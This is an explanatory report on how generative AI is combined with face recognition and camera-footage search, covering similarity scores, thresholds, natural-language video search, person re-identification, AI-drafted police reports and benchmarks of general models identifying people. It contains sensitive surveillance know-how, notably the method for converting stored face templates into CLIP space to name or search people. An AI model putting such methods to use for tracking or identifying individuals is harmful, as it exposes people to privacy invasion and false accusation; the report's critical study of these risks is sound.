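# Generative AI and surveillance: how face recognition and generative tools are combined, and what is known of their effects

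## What does generative AI add to face recognition?

Face recognition uses a computer to judge whether two pictures show the same person. Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at the American company Panoramic Research began work on it in the mid-1960s. In their system, people marked points on each photograph by hand, and the computer compared twenty distances, such as the width of the mouth. Most current systems build on work at Facebook in 2014, when researchers trained a neural network (a program that learns its calculations from examples) on photographs of 4,030 people and got far better results than earlier methods. This history comes from *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States.

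Generative AI, which produces new text, pictures or sound, is a separate technology from face recognition. Police forces and security companies have started to use the two together, mostly without changing how faces are compared. Generative AI adds steps before and after the comparison. Beforehand, a model can search recordings for moments worth examining or redraw a face image that is too poor to search with. Afterwards, it can summarize the files on the person whose name the search returns.

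### From a picture to a score

A face recognition program has three parts, one of which is a detector that finds a face in the picture, straightens and centres it, and resizes it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. Pores and single hairs disappear at that size, as do many of the scars and moles a human examiner would use to tell two similar people apart.

The feature extractor is a neural network that turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called a face template, through many layers of arithmetic. ArcFace, a widely used system, produces 512 numbers, which have no meaning to a reader individually. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs labelled by identity, adjusting it until photographs of the same person give similar templates and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones, regardless of lighting, angle or age.

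The comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score. With ArcFace the usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows $a$ and $b$ in a space of 512 dimensions:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity score between two face images runs from −1 to 1. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) measured it on clear photographs. Two pictures of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and pictures of two different people of the same sex and race scored 0.04.

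Each face recognition developer has its own scale for scores. The National Academies list ranges as different as 0 to 1 and 0 to 19,000, so scores from different products can't be compared directly. Even on a scale of 0 to 1, a score of 0.71 does not mean a 71 per cent chance that the pictures show one person. A low score may come from pictures of two different people, or from pictures of one person taken with a badly focused camera.

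The system therefore needs a threshold, the score above which it reports a match. The system's owner usually chooses it, often on the maker's advice. Some British police systems use 0.6, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Any threshold brings two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Both rates also depend heavily on picture quality.

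### One comparison or millions

Phones that unlock by face recognition and passport gates both make one-to-one checks. The person claims an identity, and the system compares a new picture with one stored picture. Anyone it wrongly rejects can usually try again.

In a one-to-many search, an investigator has a picture of an unknown person, called the probe, and no claimed identity to check. The system compares the probe's template with those in a stored collection, called the gallery, where each entry carries a name or other details. At a given error rate, a larger gallery produces more false matches. If the threshold is set so that one in a million comparisons between strangers gives a false match, a stranger is very unlikely to unlock someone's phone. At the same threshold, a single search of the Police National Database, which British forces use and which holds over 16.5 million facial records,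 would bring up sixteen or seventeen strangers.

Owners of large galleries can raise the threshold to compensate. Up to a point this causes few extra missed matches, because the highest score that any stranger reaches rises only slowly as the gallery grows. The National Academies compare this to height, since the tallest of 10,000 people is not much taller than the tallest of 1,000. Identical twins are an exception, because current algorithms cannot tell them apart.

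A harder problem is that the person may not be in the gallery, which the National Academies name as the primary source of false matches. In that case, according to the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), no candidate should score above the threshold. Researchers are still working on better ways to detect when a person is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a method for galleries that hold several photographs of each person, as many do. It checks where the top candidate's other photographs rank, since they should also be near the top if the match is correct.

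Criminal investigators often search without a similarity threshold. The search returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, in order, whether or not the person is in the gallery. Investigators accept this because the true match for a bad picture can be well down the list. In one test with a heavily blurred photograph and a gallery of 12 million, one algorithm ranked the right person sixteenth, another ranked them forty-second, and nearly all the others missed them. An investigator with no other lead would want that list, but a reviewer then has to rule out every other face on it, perhaps with little training or time.

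Live face recognition scans the faces of passers-by as cameras film them and compares each with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police want to find. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, part of its guidance for British forces, defines an alert as the notification that follows when a score passes the threshold. An officer nearby then decides whether to approach the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the passer-by's data at once, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

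In retrospective face recognition, an investigator takes a face from a recording made by a shop camera, phone or video doorbell and searches for it in a gallery after an incident. In Britain the gallery is mainly pictures that police took at earlier arrests, and forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the national database. A trained operator checks the candidates by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match with the rest of the evidence. A wrong match enters a case file, whereas in live use it can send an officer to someone within seconds. Generative tools apply mostly to retrospective searches, where investigators have recordings to go through and time to alter a picture.

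### Matching and generating

Amnesty International's report *Violations in the Shell* (2026) defines generative AI as machine learning that produces new data by mimicking its training data. A large language model, trained on a vast quantity of writing, composes an answer by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. Many picture generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. It can then start from noise and produce a new picture.

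A vision-language model can take a picture or video, such as a frame from a security camera, and answer a question about it in ordinary words. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), contrasts this in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025) with the video software already in most commercial security cameras, which detects only a fixed list of objects. In his example, the older software needs a great many pictures of zebras before it can detect one, but a vision-language model might recognize a zebra without any such pictures in its training, because it was trained on text that describes a zebra as a horse with stripes.

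Face recognition compares a picture with existing records. A match may be wrong, but a reviewer can check it by comparing the two photographs. A generative model instead produces new text or images based on what is likely given its training data. If part of a face is missing, the model fills the gap with plausible features. Cooper and Farid call such a picture "at best a good guess", and a reviewer who has no other picture of the person cannot check it.

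Face recognition and generative AI overlap technically. Both use neural networks, some developers train face recognition on synthetic faces, and an engineer can, with some difficulty, reconstruct a rough likeness of a face from its face recognition template. Even so, face recognition measures the similarity of two supplied pictures, while generative AI creates a new image that is not a photograph of a real person.

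### Three combinations

Vision-language models can be used to search recorded footage. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, built a system that takes one frame per second and asks the model a question about it, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The system keeps the frames that get a yes, with their times, for a human to assess. This kind of search can look for a jacket or a brawl without needing a face, and it may find the frame from which an investigator later takes a probe image.

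Generative restoration changes the picture itself. The user gives a model a picture of a blurred, dark or partly hidden face, asks for a clear one, and then searches with the result or publishes it. After a masked federal agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, internet users used the AI model Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent, and the altered picture led people to name a newspaper publisher as the agent.

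Once a face search produces a name, police can use it to find other records, and a language model can get through those faster than an officer can. EMSOU, a police unit for the East Midlands of England, is testing software from the American company Palantir that gathers data from many sources into one view and uses AI to summarise and translate. Computer Weekly reports that the software, Nectar, also allows investigators to profile individuals and exploit mobile phone data. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *2024 2025 police star fund project outcomes* describes another trial, a South Yorkshire prototype that uses language models to summarise case files, pick out key people and events, and flag inconsistencies.

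### An invented case

Suppose a man steals the day's cash from a shop in an English town. The shop's only camera hangs high above the door, and in its best frame his face is about twenty pixels wide, blurred by movement and half turned away. The police also collect 600 hours of recordings from nearby streets.

An officer asks a vision-language model to find a man in a grey hooded jacket with a blue rucksack. Sampled at one frame a second, the recordings contain 2.16 million frames, and the model returns forty. The thief may have passed a camera between two sampled frames, or the model may have missed the rucksack. Anyone is unlikely to notice, because nobody looks at the frames the model left out. The forty may also include a different man in a grey jacket, or a man whose rucksack the model invented. Cavasin and colleagues warn that ambiguous pictures can lead to inventions of this kind.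 Suppose the officer settles on the wrong man, who walked quickly past a bank at ten past four.

Someone might ask an image model to sharpen an unclear picture of a face before running a face recognition search. The model returns a crisp, front-facing portrait. The original picture would probably have scored low against everyone in the database, which an experienced operator would have taken as a sign that it was too poor to use. The portrait removes that warning. Much of its nose and jaw comes from the model's training data, and the search returns whoever in the database resembles them.

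The search returns twenty faces. Police have never arrested either the thief or the man by the bank, so all twenty are wrong, but the list looks the same as one that includes the right man. The reviewer compares the candidates with the portrait instead of the original frame and picks the fourth.

A language model then summarises the police records on number four. It might attribute another man's arrest to him because they share a name, or treat an old witness interview as a sign that he was a suspect. More dangerously, it could accurately repeat a false record that a street camera saw him near the shop at ten past four. The file contains that sighting only because the face search misidentified the man by the bank as him. An investigator who reads of both a sighting and a face match may count them as two pieces of evidence, when the sighting is just the same false match.

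British procedure contains checks against this. The Home Office treats a retrospective match as one piece of intelligence, and officers must still investigate and gather evidence as usual. In the hypothetical case, much would depend on whether an officer went back to the original frame.

### What supporters expect and critics fear

Supporters mainly value the time these tools save. *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the British government's June 2026 announcement of a national centre for AI in policing, cites a kidnapping case in which a trial tool reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, followed by an early guilty plea. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, expects the centre's work to free the equivalent of 3,000 extra officers. In *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Home Office hopes that officers will find key information in minutes rather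 than days. Cavasin and colleagues, two of whom work for a security company, report that the most reliable model in their test cut review time by more than 85 per cent. For face recognition itself, the Home Office cites cases including two from South Wales Police, which arrested within 48 hours a man who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her, and used live cameras to find a missing 14-year-old girl.

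Critics start from the same saving. Stanley observes that nobody would pay officers to stand on every block around the clock, noting what each passer-by wears and who is with them, but argues that software could come to do the equivalent. In March 2025 he estimated that running video through a commercial model cost about ten cents an hour, or $2.40 a day for a camera that runs continuously. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also fears the fall in the time and labour that surveillance takes, and supports bans on government use of face recognition. Amnesty International holds that indiscriminate mass surveillance, with or without face recognition, is never a proportionate interference with privacy.

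Some who sell the technology worry about its use to compile records. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but refused to let the US government use his company Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance. He argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Stanley also expects false accusations from tools that work badly but are just reliable enough that people stop checking them.

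## How do language models search and describe camera footage?

Long before language models, police and shop owners could search recorded video by choosing "person" or "red car" from a fixed list. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, compares those tools, which offered a few dozen preset searches, with new ones that accept almost any request in ordinary language. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," said a European official whose country uses the technology. An intelligence officer can ask for two men handing a bag to each other, or for a vehicle that has passed the same spot several times in a short period.

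Older software attaches tags such as "backpack" or "red" to footage as it records, and a later search looks up the tags. Newer software stores a numerical summary of each clip and checks whether the clip fits a request only when somebody types one.

### From footage to numbers

The chip maker NVIDIA describes one such system in *Search Workflow*, the guide to its blueprint for video search. The software divides a recording into short clips, and a neural network computes an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers, like a face template, but this one represents what is happening in the clip. A detector also finds people and objects in the frames, and a tracker links the detections over time so that a man walking across the view counts as one object. Another network computes an embedding of each object's appearance, including clothing and anything carried, which has 1,152 numbers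 in the standard set-up. The system stores the action and appearance embeddings in separate indexes.

A model can compare a typed sentence with a video clip because it converts both into lists of numbers in the same space. The Chinese camera maker Hikvision describes its AcuSeek search this way. In June 2025 it launched a recorder with the feature, built on its Guanlan models (Hikvision, 2025). Developers train such models much as they train face recognition, except that they pair each picture with its caption rather than a second photograph of the same person.

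Some systems store text descriptions instead. NVIDIA's *VSS Blueprint Integration* describes a method in which a vision-language model writes a caption for each stretch of video, based on selected frames, and the search runs over the captions. A reviewer can read a caption to see why a clip matched. But if the model wrote "a man walks past a bank" and left out his blue rucksack, a search for the rucksack will probably miss him.

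Footage can become unsearchable before anyone looks for it. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval*, note that ordinary detectors often miss people who are lying down or have fallen, and anyone they miss gets no appearance embedding. NVIDIA's blueprint has an optional setting that saves storage by skipping clips similar to recent ones, and those clips never appear in results. By default, the blueprint deletes all embeddings after 48 hours, although the video remains.

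### A search always has a nearest clip

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an officer types "man in a green jacket" and the text network returns the query vector (0.6, 0.8). The archive holds clip A at (0.8, 0.6), clip B at (1, 0) and clip C at (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the sum of the products:

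$$s_A = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96$$
$$s_B = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.60$$
$$s_C = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.80$$

The officer sees A, then C, then B. If A was the only clip of the man and the camera that recorded it had been off that day, the same search would return C, then B. As in a face search without a threshold, C would rank first only because it is the closest match among the remaining clips.

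A minimum score would help here, since a cut-off of 0.9 would return nothing. Operators can set one on NVIDIA's search page, but according to the guide, the best value varies with the footage. Without a cut-off, the page shows the ten nearest clips.

In the chat version of the tool, a vision-language model also checks the search results. It splits the request into conditions, such as "person" and "carrying boxes", views a clip and marks each condition true or false. To save time and computing, it checks only the top five results by default, and the user sees the rest unchecked. A rejected clip stays on the list with a red badge. The check can flag wrong clips near the top, but by default it doesn't look for matching clips that the ranking left out.

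Requests that join an action to an appearance go through both indexes. For "a person carrying boxes in green jacket", the system finds clips of people carrying boxes and then reorders them by how well the jacket fits. The default formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{r + 60} + 0.5\,a$$

where $r$ is the clip's place in the action ranking and $a$ its normalised appearance score. Falling from first place to tenth costs a clip about 0.002, and a gain of 0.01 in appearance is worth 0.005. Once a clip has got through the action search, then, the jacket largely decides its place. When the action search finds only weak matches, the system drops the action and looks for the jacket alone. NVIDIA's example is "person running in green jacket", a search that could then return people in green jackets who are standing still.

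NVIDIA lists irrelevant results and trouble with negation among the known issues. A search for people without a yellow hat may return the same clips as a search for people with one, which is a serious fault for an investigator trying to rule someone out.

### Alerts set by a sentence

A live alert uses the same comparison, but the system stores the request and checks new footage against it as the cameras film. Dahua, another Chinese camera maker, calls its version text-defined alarms. *Addressing video surveillance pain points with the Dahua Xinghan Large-Scale AI Models* gives the example "alert me when someone enters the restricted zone wearing a backpack", which the user types instead of training an algorithm. Like live face recognition, an alert needs a threshold, because nobody is reviewing a ranked list of results. If the threshold is too low, guards get so many false alarms that they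 learn to ignore them.

The American company Flock Safety, best known for licence-plate cameras, has a similar tool for police. Reporters at WIRED reconstructed part of its interface from code that the company sends to officers' browsers. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, officers can have part of a city watched continuously until someone appears who fits a typed description, which can be as loose as "person wearing scrubs".

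A watchlist for live face recognition contains people the police have chosen, whereas a typed description selects everybody who fits it. Near a hospital, that could be hundreds of people a day. Users can also type requests that a menu of objects would not include. Stanley imagines a user typing "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood", or asking for anyone who is behaving suspiciously, in which case what counts as suspicious would depend on the model. Flock blocks some search terms, including ones about race, ethnicity and religion, although police searches reviewed for 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* sometimes named a target's race.

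### Following a person whose face never matches

Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, advertises a free-text search that returns results "without facial recognition". The tool accepts requests such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and can also search the cameras of other agencies, businesses and neighbouring properties whose owners have agreed to share. Police can therefore follow a person from street to street by their clothing, without a face template.

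In NVIDIA's blueprint, the operator pauses a clip and selects the box around a person. The system then compares the appearance embedding stored for that person with those from other footage and returns the most similar ones, with the time and camera for each. Researchers call this person re-identification. By repeating the search from each new sighting, the operator can piece together a route. If a camera on the route captures a clear face or a number plate, the police may also get the person's name.

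Clothing is an unreliable way to identify someone, because people can change clothes and others may wear the same ones. Gait recognition instead computes a template from a walking person's outline over several strides, and it can work from behind or at distances where the face is too blurred to recognize. The Financial Times reporting mentions searches for a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. These searches must rely on something that stays the same, such as gait, build or face.

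Vehicles are easier to follow. According to a Flock Safety product sheet, the company's cameras make a car searchable by its appearance even when the plate is not visible, and FreeForm accepts searches such as "dark SUV with rear bumper damage". A newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, can search for people and vehicles by their pattern of movement alone, with no plate, name or crime to start from, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, which relays another WIRED investigation. Flock replied that the tool is still in testing.

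### What the tests found

Researchers test person search by giving a system a written description and a large set of pictures, and counting how often the right picture ranks near the top. *Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval* (2026) describes one such test, part of the AI City Challenge 2026. Its 36,773 pictures consist of one target for each of 1,978 descriptions and 34,795 distractors from real surveillance scenes. The test is hard because many distractors look much like the targets. But the person sought is always in the set, so a good score is little evidence of how a system performs when that person was never filmed.

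Search results depend on the wording of the description as well as the model. Park and colleagues point out that a search for a dark-haired person in a long-sleeved hoodie and a skirt may return many people in a crowd, while adding that the person is holding a gun cuts the list sharply. But witnesses mostly remember hair and clothes. The researchers assembled 267,885 pictures labelled with 65 attributes, trained on 26 of the attributes and held back the other 39 to test how well a model handles descriptions that were not in its training data. Their model beat the rival methods on the full set. Only 3,835 of the pictures came from anomaly footage or an image generator, the two sources they added to cover rare events such as fighting or holding a knife. They attribute the difficulty of surveillance pictures to low resolution, fine detail and the differences between such footage and the pictures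 used to train general models.

*Find Them All* (2025), a benchmark of vision-language models on re-identification, raises a further doubt about laboratory scores. Most existing video datasets consist of pedestrians already cropped out of the scene, which is far from raw footage. The benchmark's researchers built a more realistic set from three collections of real video, but GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, and the researchers concede that such detailed ones may not be available in practice.

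Detecting abnormal events without a description of them is harder still. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut two standard collections of surveillance video, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether each clip showed anything abnormal. With one of the prompts and three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, every clip the model flagged was abnormal (100 per cent precision), but it flagged only 4.5 per cent of the abnormal clips (its recall).

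Adding a list of the abnormal events to look for, such as fighting and theft, raised recall to 53.3 per cent and lowered precision to 81.2. The usual combined measure, F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.812 \times 0.533}{0.812 + 0.533} = 0.64$$

and this was the best result in the study. On CHAD, which has sharper pictures, the best was 0.48, with two-thirds of the abnormal clips missed. Longer and more careful instructions did not reliably help. The list of events did, which is awkward for the main selling point of these tools, since a user who has to name in advance what might go wrong is partly back to the old menu. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025, and stronger ones may well do better.

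Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question and found a different pattern of errors in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, a study with a co-author from the Dutch National Policelab AI. Four small open models each described a video in writing, and a separate language model judged which label the description supported. On RWF-2000, a set of real clips labelled as fights or normal scenes, accuracy ranged from 82 to 86 per cent. The models wrongly reported a fight in 8.5 to 24.5 per cent of the normal clips.

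Because fights are rare, most alarms would be false even at these rates. If VideoLLaMA-3, the model with the fewest false alarms, checked 1,000 clips of which one showed a fight, its 8.5 per cent rate would produce about 85 false alarms. Its accuracy figure implies that it would catch the real fight about three times in four. The false-alarm rate on real street footage could be lower, since much of it is less eventful than the normal clips in a test set, but most alarms would still be false. Blurring faces to protect privacy raised the false-alarm rate of all four models by between 2 and 10.5 percentage points. Benschop and colleagues conclude that such models show promise for simple tasks like detecting fights but are not reliable enough for complex surveillance without a human.

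All of these tests used prepared datasets. Stanley, however, cites a trial of one security company's new product by IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry. Some of the results were "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". The tools of 2025 probably gave similarly mixed results.

### Reports drafted from body-camera recordings

Language models also write up what cameras record. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One, which transcribes the sound from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first draft of the police report. The officer fills in gaps that the tool leaves on purpose, corrects the text and signs it. Because the draft is based on sound, it leaves out actions that nobody mentions aloud unless the officer adds them.

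*No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues, tested whether AI assistance saves police officers time on reports. It covered 85 patrol officers and 755 reports in one American department. Officers with AI assistance took about as long over their reports as officers without it. A trial in one department can't settle the matter, and the software has changed since, but the result gives reason not to assume that AI saves time. Checking and correcting a draft also takes time, and skipping the check is a poor way to save it.

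The EFF reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One saved only the officer's edited report, not the first draft. Axon designed it that way, and one of its managers said the company wanted to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work. Without the first draft, nobody, including a defence lawyer, can tell whether the software or the officer introduced a false statement. The recording shows much of what happened, but it can't show which words in the report are the officer's own recollection, which courts often rely on reports to provide.

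Officers have used Draft One for more than routine incidents. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* describes a sheriff's office that searched for a woman who had had an abortion and used Draft One to help write the report. The tool's tasks included summarising a discussion of "the legal implications of the situation", where a small change of wording could matter.

### When watching costs almost nothing

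Civil-liberties groups object to plain-language search even where it works well. The cost of human watchers has protected people who did nothing to attract attention, even without a law to protect them, and Stanley expects software to remove that cost. He also expects that, unless someone prevents it, automated systems will monitor compliance with nearly every rule that can be enforced by looking at people. Schneier similarly distinguishes mass surveillance, the collection of records on everyone that computers and networks made possible, from mass spying, which AI makes possible by working out what the records mean.

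A city may not need new cameras. Flock's free-text search for people requires a full video camera, but the ACLU of Maine reports that the company is adding video to its plate readers, with live feeds and 15-second clips. Cameras that a city approved for reading number plates could then be used for much else.

Supporters reply that these tools are meant to save labour. Flock quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police department who used to look through as many as 6,000 results for one car and now gets three. *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Flock has also published a searchable collection of more than 3,000 cases in which it says its technology helped police find suspects, vehicles or missing people. Flock chose these examples, and they don't include searches that led nowhere or to the wrong person. They also don't show how many of the cases police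 would have solved anyway. Still, typing a description is almost certainly quicker than watching days of video, which matters when police are looking for a missing child.

Supporters and critics agree that the labour of watching footage is disappearing, but they disagree about what should replace it as a limit on surveillance. The supporters' case is strongest when police search after a reported crime, because the crime supplies a time, a place and a reason. A standing alert for a type of clothing, or a search for unusual patterns of movement, can begin without any crime, and the labour of watching used to be the main limit on surveillance of this kind. Flock points to access controls, search histories and audit logs. Logs can partly replace that limit, but only if somebody outside the investigation reads them and can act on what they find.

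## Can a general-purpose AI model identify a person from a picture?

A general-purpose vision-language model, trained on all kinds of pictures and text, might be able to name a person in a picture in two ways. It could compare the person's face with a photograph of a known person, as a face recognition program does, or it could use other clues, such as a staff badge, a street sign, clothes or other pictures of the person. In recent tests, general models compared faces less reliably than specialised programs when the threshold for a match had to be strict, but several were already good at combining scattered clues.

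### Comparing two faces

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested 27 models that anyone can download on datasets that developers use to test face recognition programs. They gave each model two photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. Each dataset supplied 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Nearly half of the models averaged less than 54 per cent.

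The best model tested, Qwen2-VL-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person for 93.3 per cent of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photographs from the web. Its accuracy fell to 66.0 per cent on AgeDB, where the two photographs are about thirty years apart. Across six collections, it averaged 81.1 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent for a specialised program. The test excluded commercial models because of licences on the photographs.

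A yes-or-no answer to whether two pictures show the same person gives no threshold to adjust, so Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked nine open models for a number from 0 to 100, which works as a similarity score. They compared the models by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate and the false non-match rate are the same. Guessing gives a rate of 50 per cent, while a system with a rate of 5 per cent accepts 5 per cent of the pairs that show different people and rejects 5 per cent of the pairs that show the same person.

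Researchers found that the best general-purpose model had an equal error rate (the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally frequent) of 8.5 per cent on IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames, and 34.4 per cent on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which has equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups. FaceLLM-8B, a model adapted for faces, had rates of 5.1 and 29.5 per cent. Another model was dropped because it only ever returned two different numbers. The researchers attributed the difference between the datasets to the number of pictures. IJB-C often has many of each person, and averaging the scores removes much of the noise. An investigator with one frame from a shop camera is closer to the RFW case.

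Errors also differed between groups, though the studies conflict on how. In the fairness study, all eight models did worst on African faces in RFW. FaceLLM-8B had an equal error rate of 35.3 per cent on them, against 21.2 for its best group, which the paper labels Asian. The earlier Idiap benchmark tested several of the same models on RFW, and every model did best on white faces. One of the papers may have swapped two labels. On IJB-C, five of the eight models in the fairness study did worst on white faces, the reverse of the usual finding for specialised programs. Gaps between women and men were smaller, at most 3.8 percentage points. Ovis1.5 had nearly equal false match rates across the groups in RFW, but this was because it was close to guessing for everyone.

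These models were small, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) used larger ones, testing four open models on 200,000 pairs of photos from LFW. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had an equal error rate of 1.3 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for the best of three specialised programs.

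That comparison probably makes Gemma look better than it is. Idiap's specialised program was right on 99.8 per cent of its LFW pairs, so 5.6 per cent is oddly high. The three programs also missed about 6 per cent of true matches at both of the study's strict thresholds. This suggests that a fixed share of the photographs had problems before any comparison, perhaps when software cropped the faces. Gemma received the whole photograph, including hair and background, although it was told to ignore the background.

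The strict thresholds matter more for policing. At one false match in 10,000 comparisons, Gemma missed 21.4 per cent of true matches, partly because these models mostly return scores in steps of 0.05, which makes it impossible to set the threshold finely. Even at that rate, a search of Britain's Police National Database would return about 1,650 false matches. The search would also be very slow. The fairness study needed about twenty days on a powerful graphics processor to run 10,000 comparisons, many of them involving dozens of pictures, through a single model. A specialised program is much faster because each comparison involves only two short lists of numbers.

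A general model might still help review the few candidates that a specialised search returns, because it can explain its score in words. Gemma, for instance, wrote of a shared "oval face shape and high cheekbones". Estrada-Real and colleagues caution that an explanation need not reflect how the model reached its score, and cite earlier work in which models mentioned facial features that nobody could verify in the pictures. When they gave a third model the scores and explanations from two others, its accuracy was hardly different from when it had the scores alone, so the explanations add little evidence.

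No test here covers the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Faces the model already knows

A model can sometimes name a person from a picture without another photograph to compare it with, because its training data included captioned pictures of that person. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) tested this with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. For each photograph of a celebrity, CLIP picked the closest match from 500 celebrity names. It was right for 88.7 per cent of photographs, compared with 0.2 per cent expected by chance.

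CLIP's accuracy depends heavily on how famous a person is. In a second test on LFW, it named 16 per cent of the people who had one picture in the collection and 87 per cent of those with more than fifty. The number of pictures is a rough measure of how often a person appears online. The task is also easier when the list of names always includes the right one, so the researchers then left half of the people off the list and set a threshold at which CLIP would wrongly name 1 per cent of them. It correctly named 55.5 per cent of the people still on the list.

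Some models do badly at naming even celebrities when they have no list of names to choose from. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5-14B named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each, Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four, and the Chinese businessman Jack Ma in none. Recognising a person can also affect a model's answers to other questions. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) measured how far recognising a celebrity shifted a model's estimate of the person's age, and the expected shift was more than a year for Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 Flash.

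This ability extends to stored face templates. Rubab and colleagues converted templates into CLIP's space with one formula:

$$\tilde{c} = (a - \mu_a)W + \mu_c$$

Here $a$ is the template, and $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the average template and the average CLIP embedding. $W$ is a grid of numbers, chosen to bring the converted templates of a set of training photographs as close as possible to CLIP's embeddings of the same photographs. Fitting it takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. For celebrities who were not in the training photographs, converted templates from one face recognition network led to the right name out of 500 in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent for ArcFace templates.

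Naming would fail for most people because they aren't famous enough. But the conversion also lets someone search a gallery of templates by description, whether or not the people in it are famous. With simple queries such as "an old person", the search was about as accurate on converted templates as on CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs. An organisation that keeps only templates, without names or pictures, therefore holds more personal information than it may realise.

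### Clues around the face

When face comparison fails, the rest of the picture may still narrow down who someone is. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online, and asked models to infer each person's gender, age, education, marital status, income, home and occupation. Sixty human judges did the same for ten videos each.

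Zhang and colleagues call the models' ability superhuman, but their results only partly support this. On occupation, GPT-4o mini was right in 76.9 per cent of its answers and the human judges in 29.9 per cent. However, the model replied "unknown" in 96.5 per cent of cases, while the judges always chose an occupation. Qwen-VL-Max answered more often and was right in 35.1 per cent of its answers, or about 27 per cent of all the videos, slightly below the judges. It did better than the judges on gender and worse on age. On income, it was right 18.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing among the six brackets.

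The reasons the models gave were unreliable here too. They often cited common objects such as phones as evidence, though these tended to make the answers worse. Accuracy rose from 12 to 39 per cent as the share of the video in which a person was visible increased, so the person's appearance and behaviour probably supplied much of the information.

Knowing someone's age and job is far from enough to identify them. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the step in between, linking separate pieces of information to one individual. The benchmark includes 40 invented people, each with ten linked pictures and a written profile. Together with images from public datasets, it has 1,119 pictures and covers 36 private attributes, including health, bank details and home address. Four of its nine tasks test perception, such as finding a face or reading a card number. The other five test reasoning,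 such as deciding whether two pictures show the same person or connecting a written record with a photograph.

Among more than 50 models, the best perception score was 0.58 out of 1, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best reasoning score was 0.87, from the open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning, more than perception, drives the risk to privacy. The gap between the two scores is weak evidence for this, because they come from different tasks. Better evidence is that the Qwen3-VL versions that write out their reasoning before answering beat the ordinary versions at all three sizes, though only by 0.03 to 0.04. Size made less difference, as the version with 4 billion parameters scored almost the same as the one with 32 billion.

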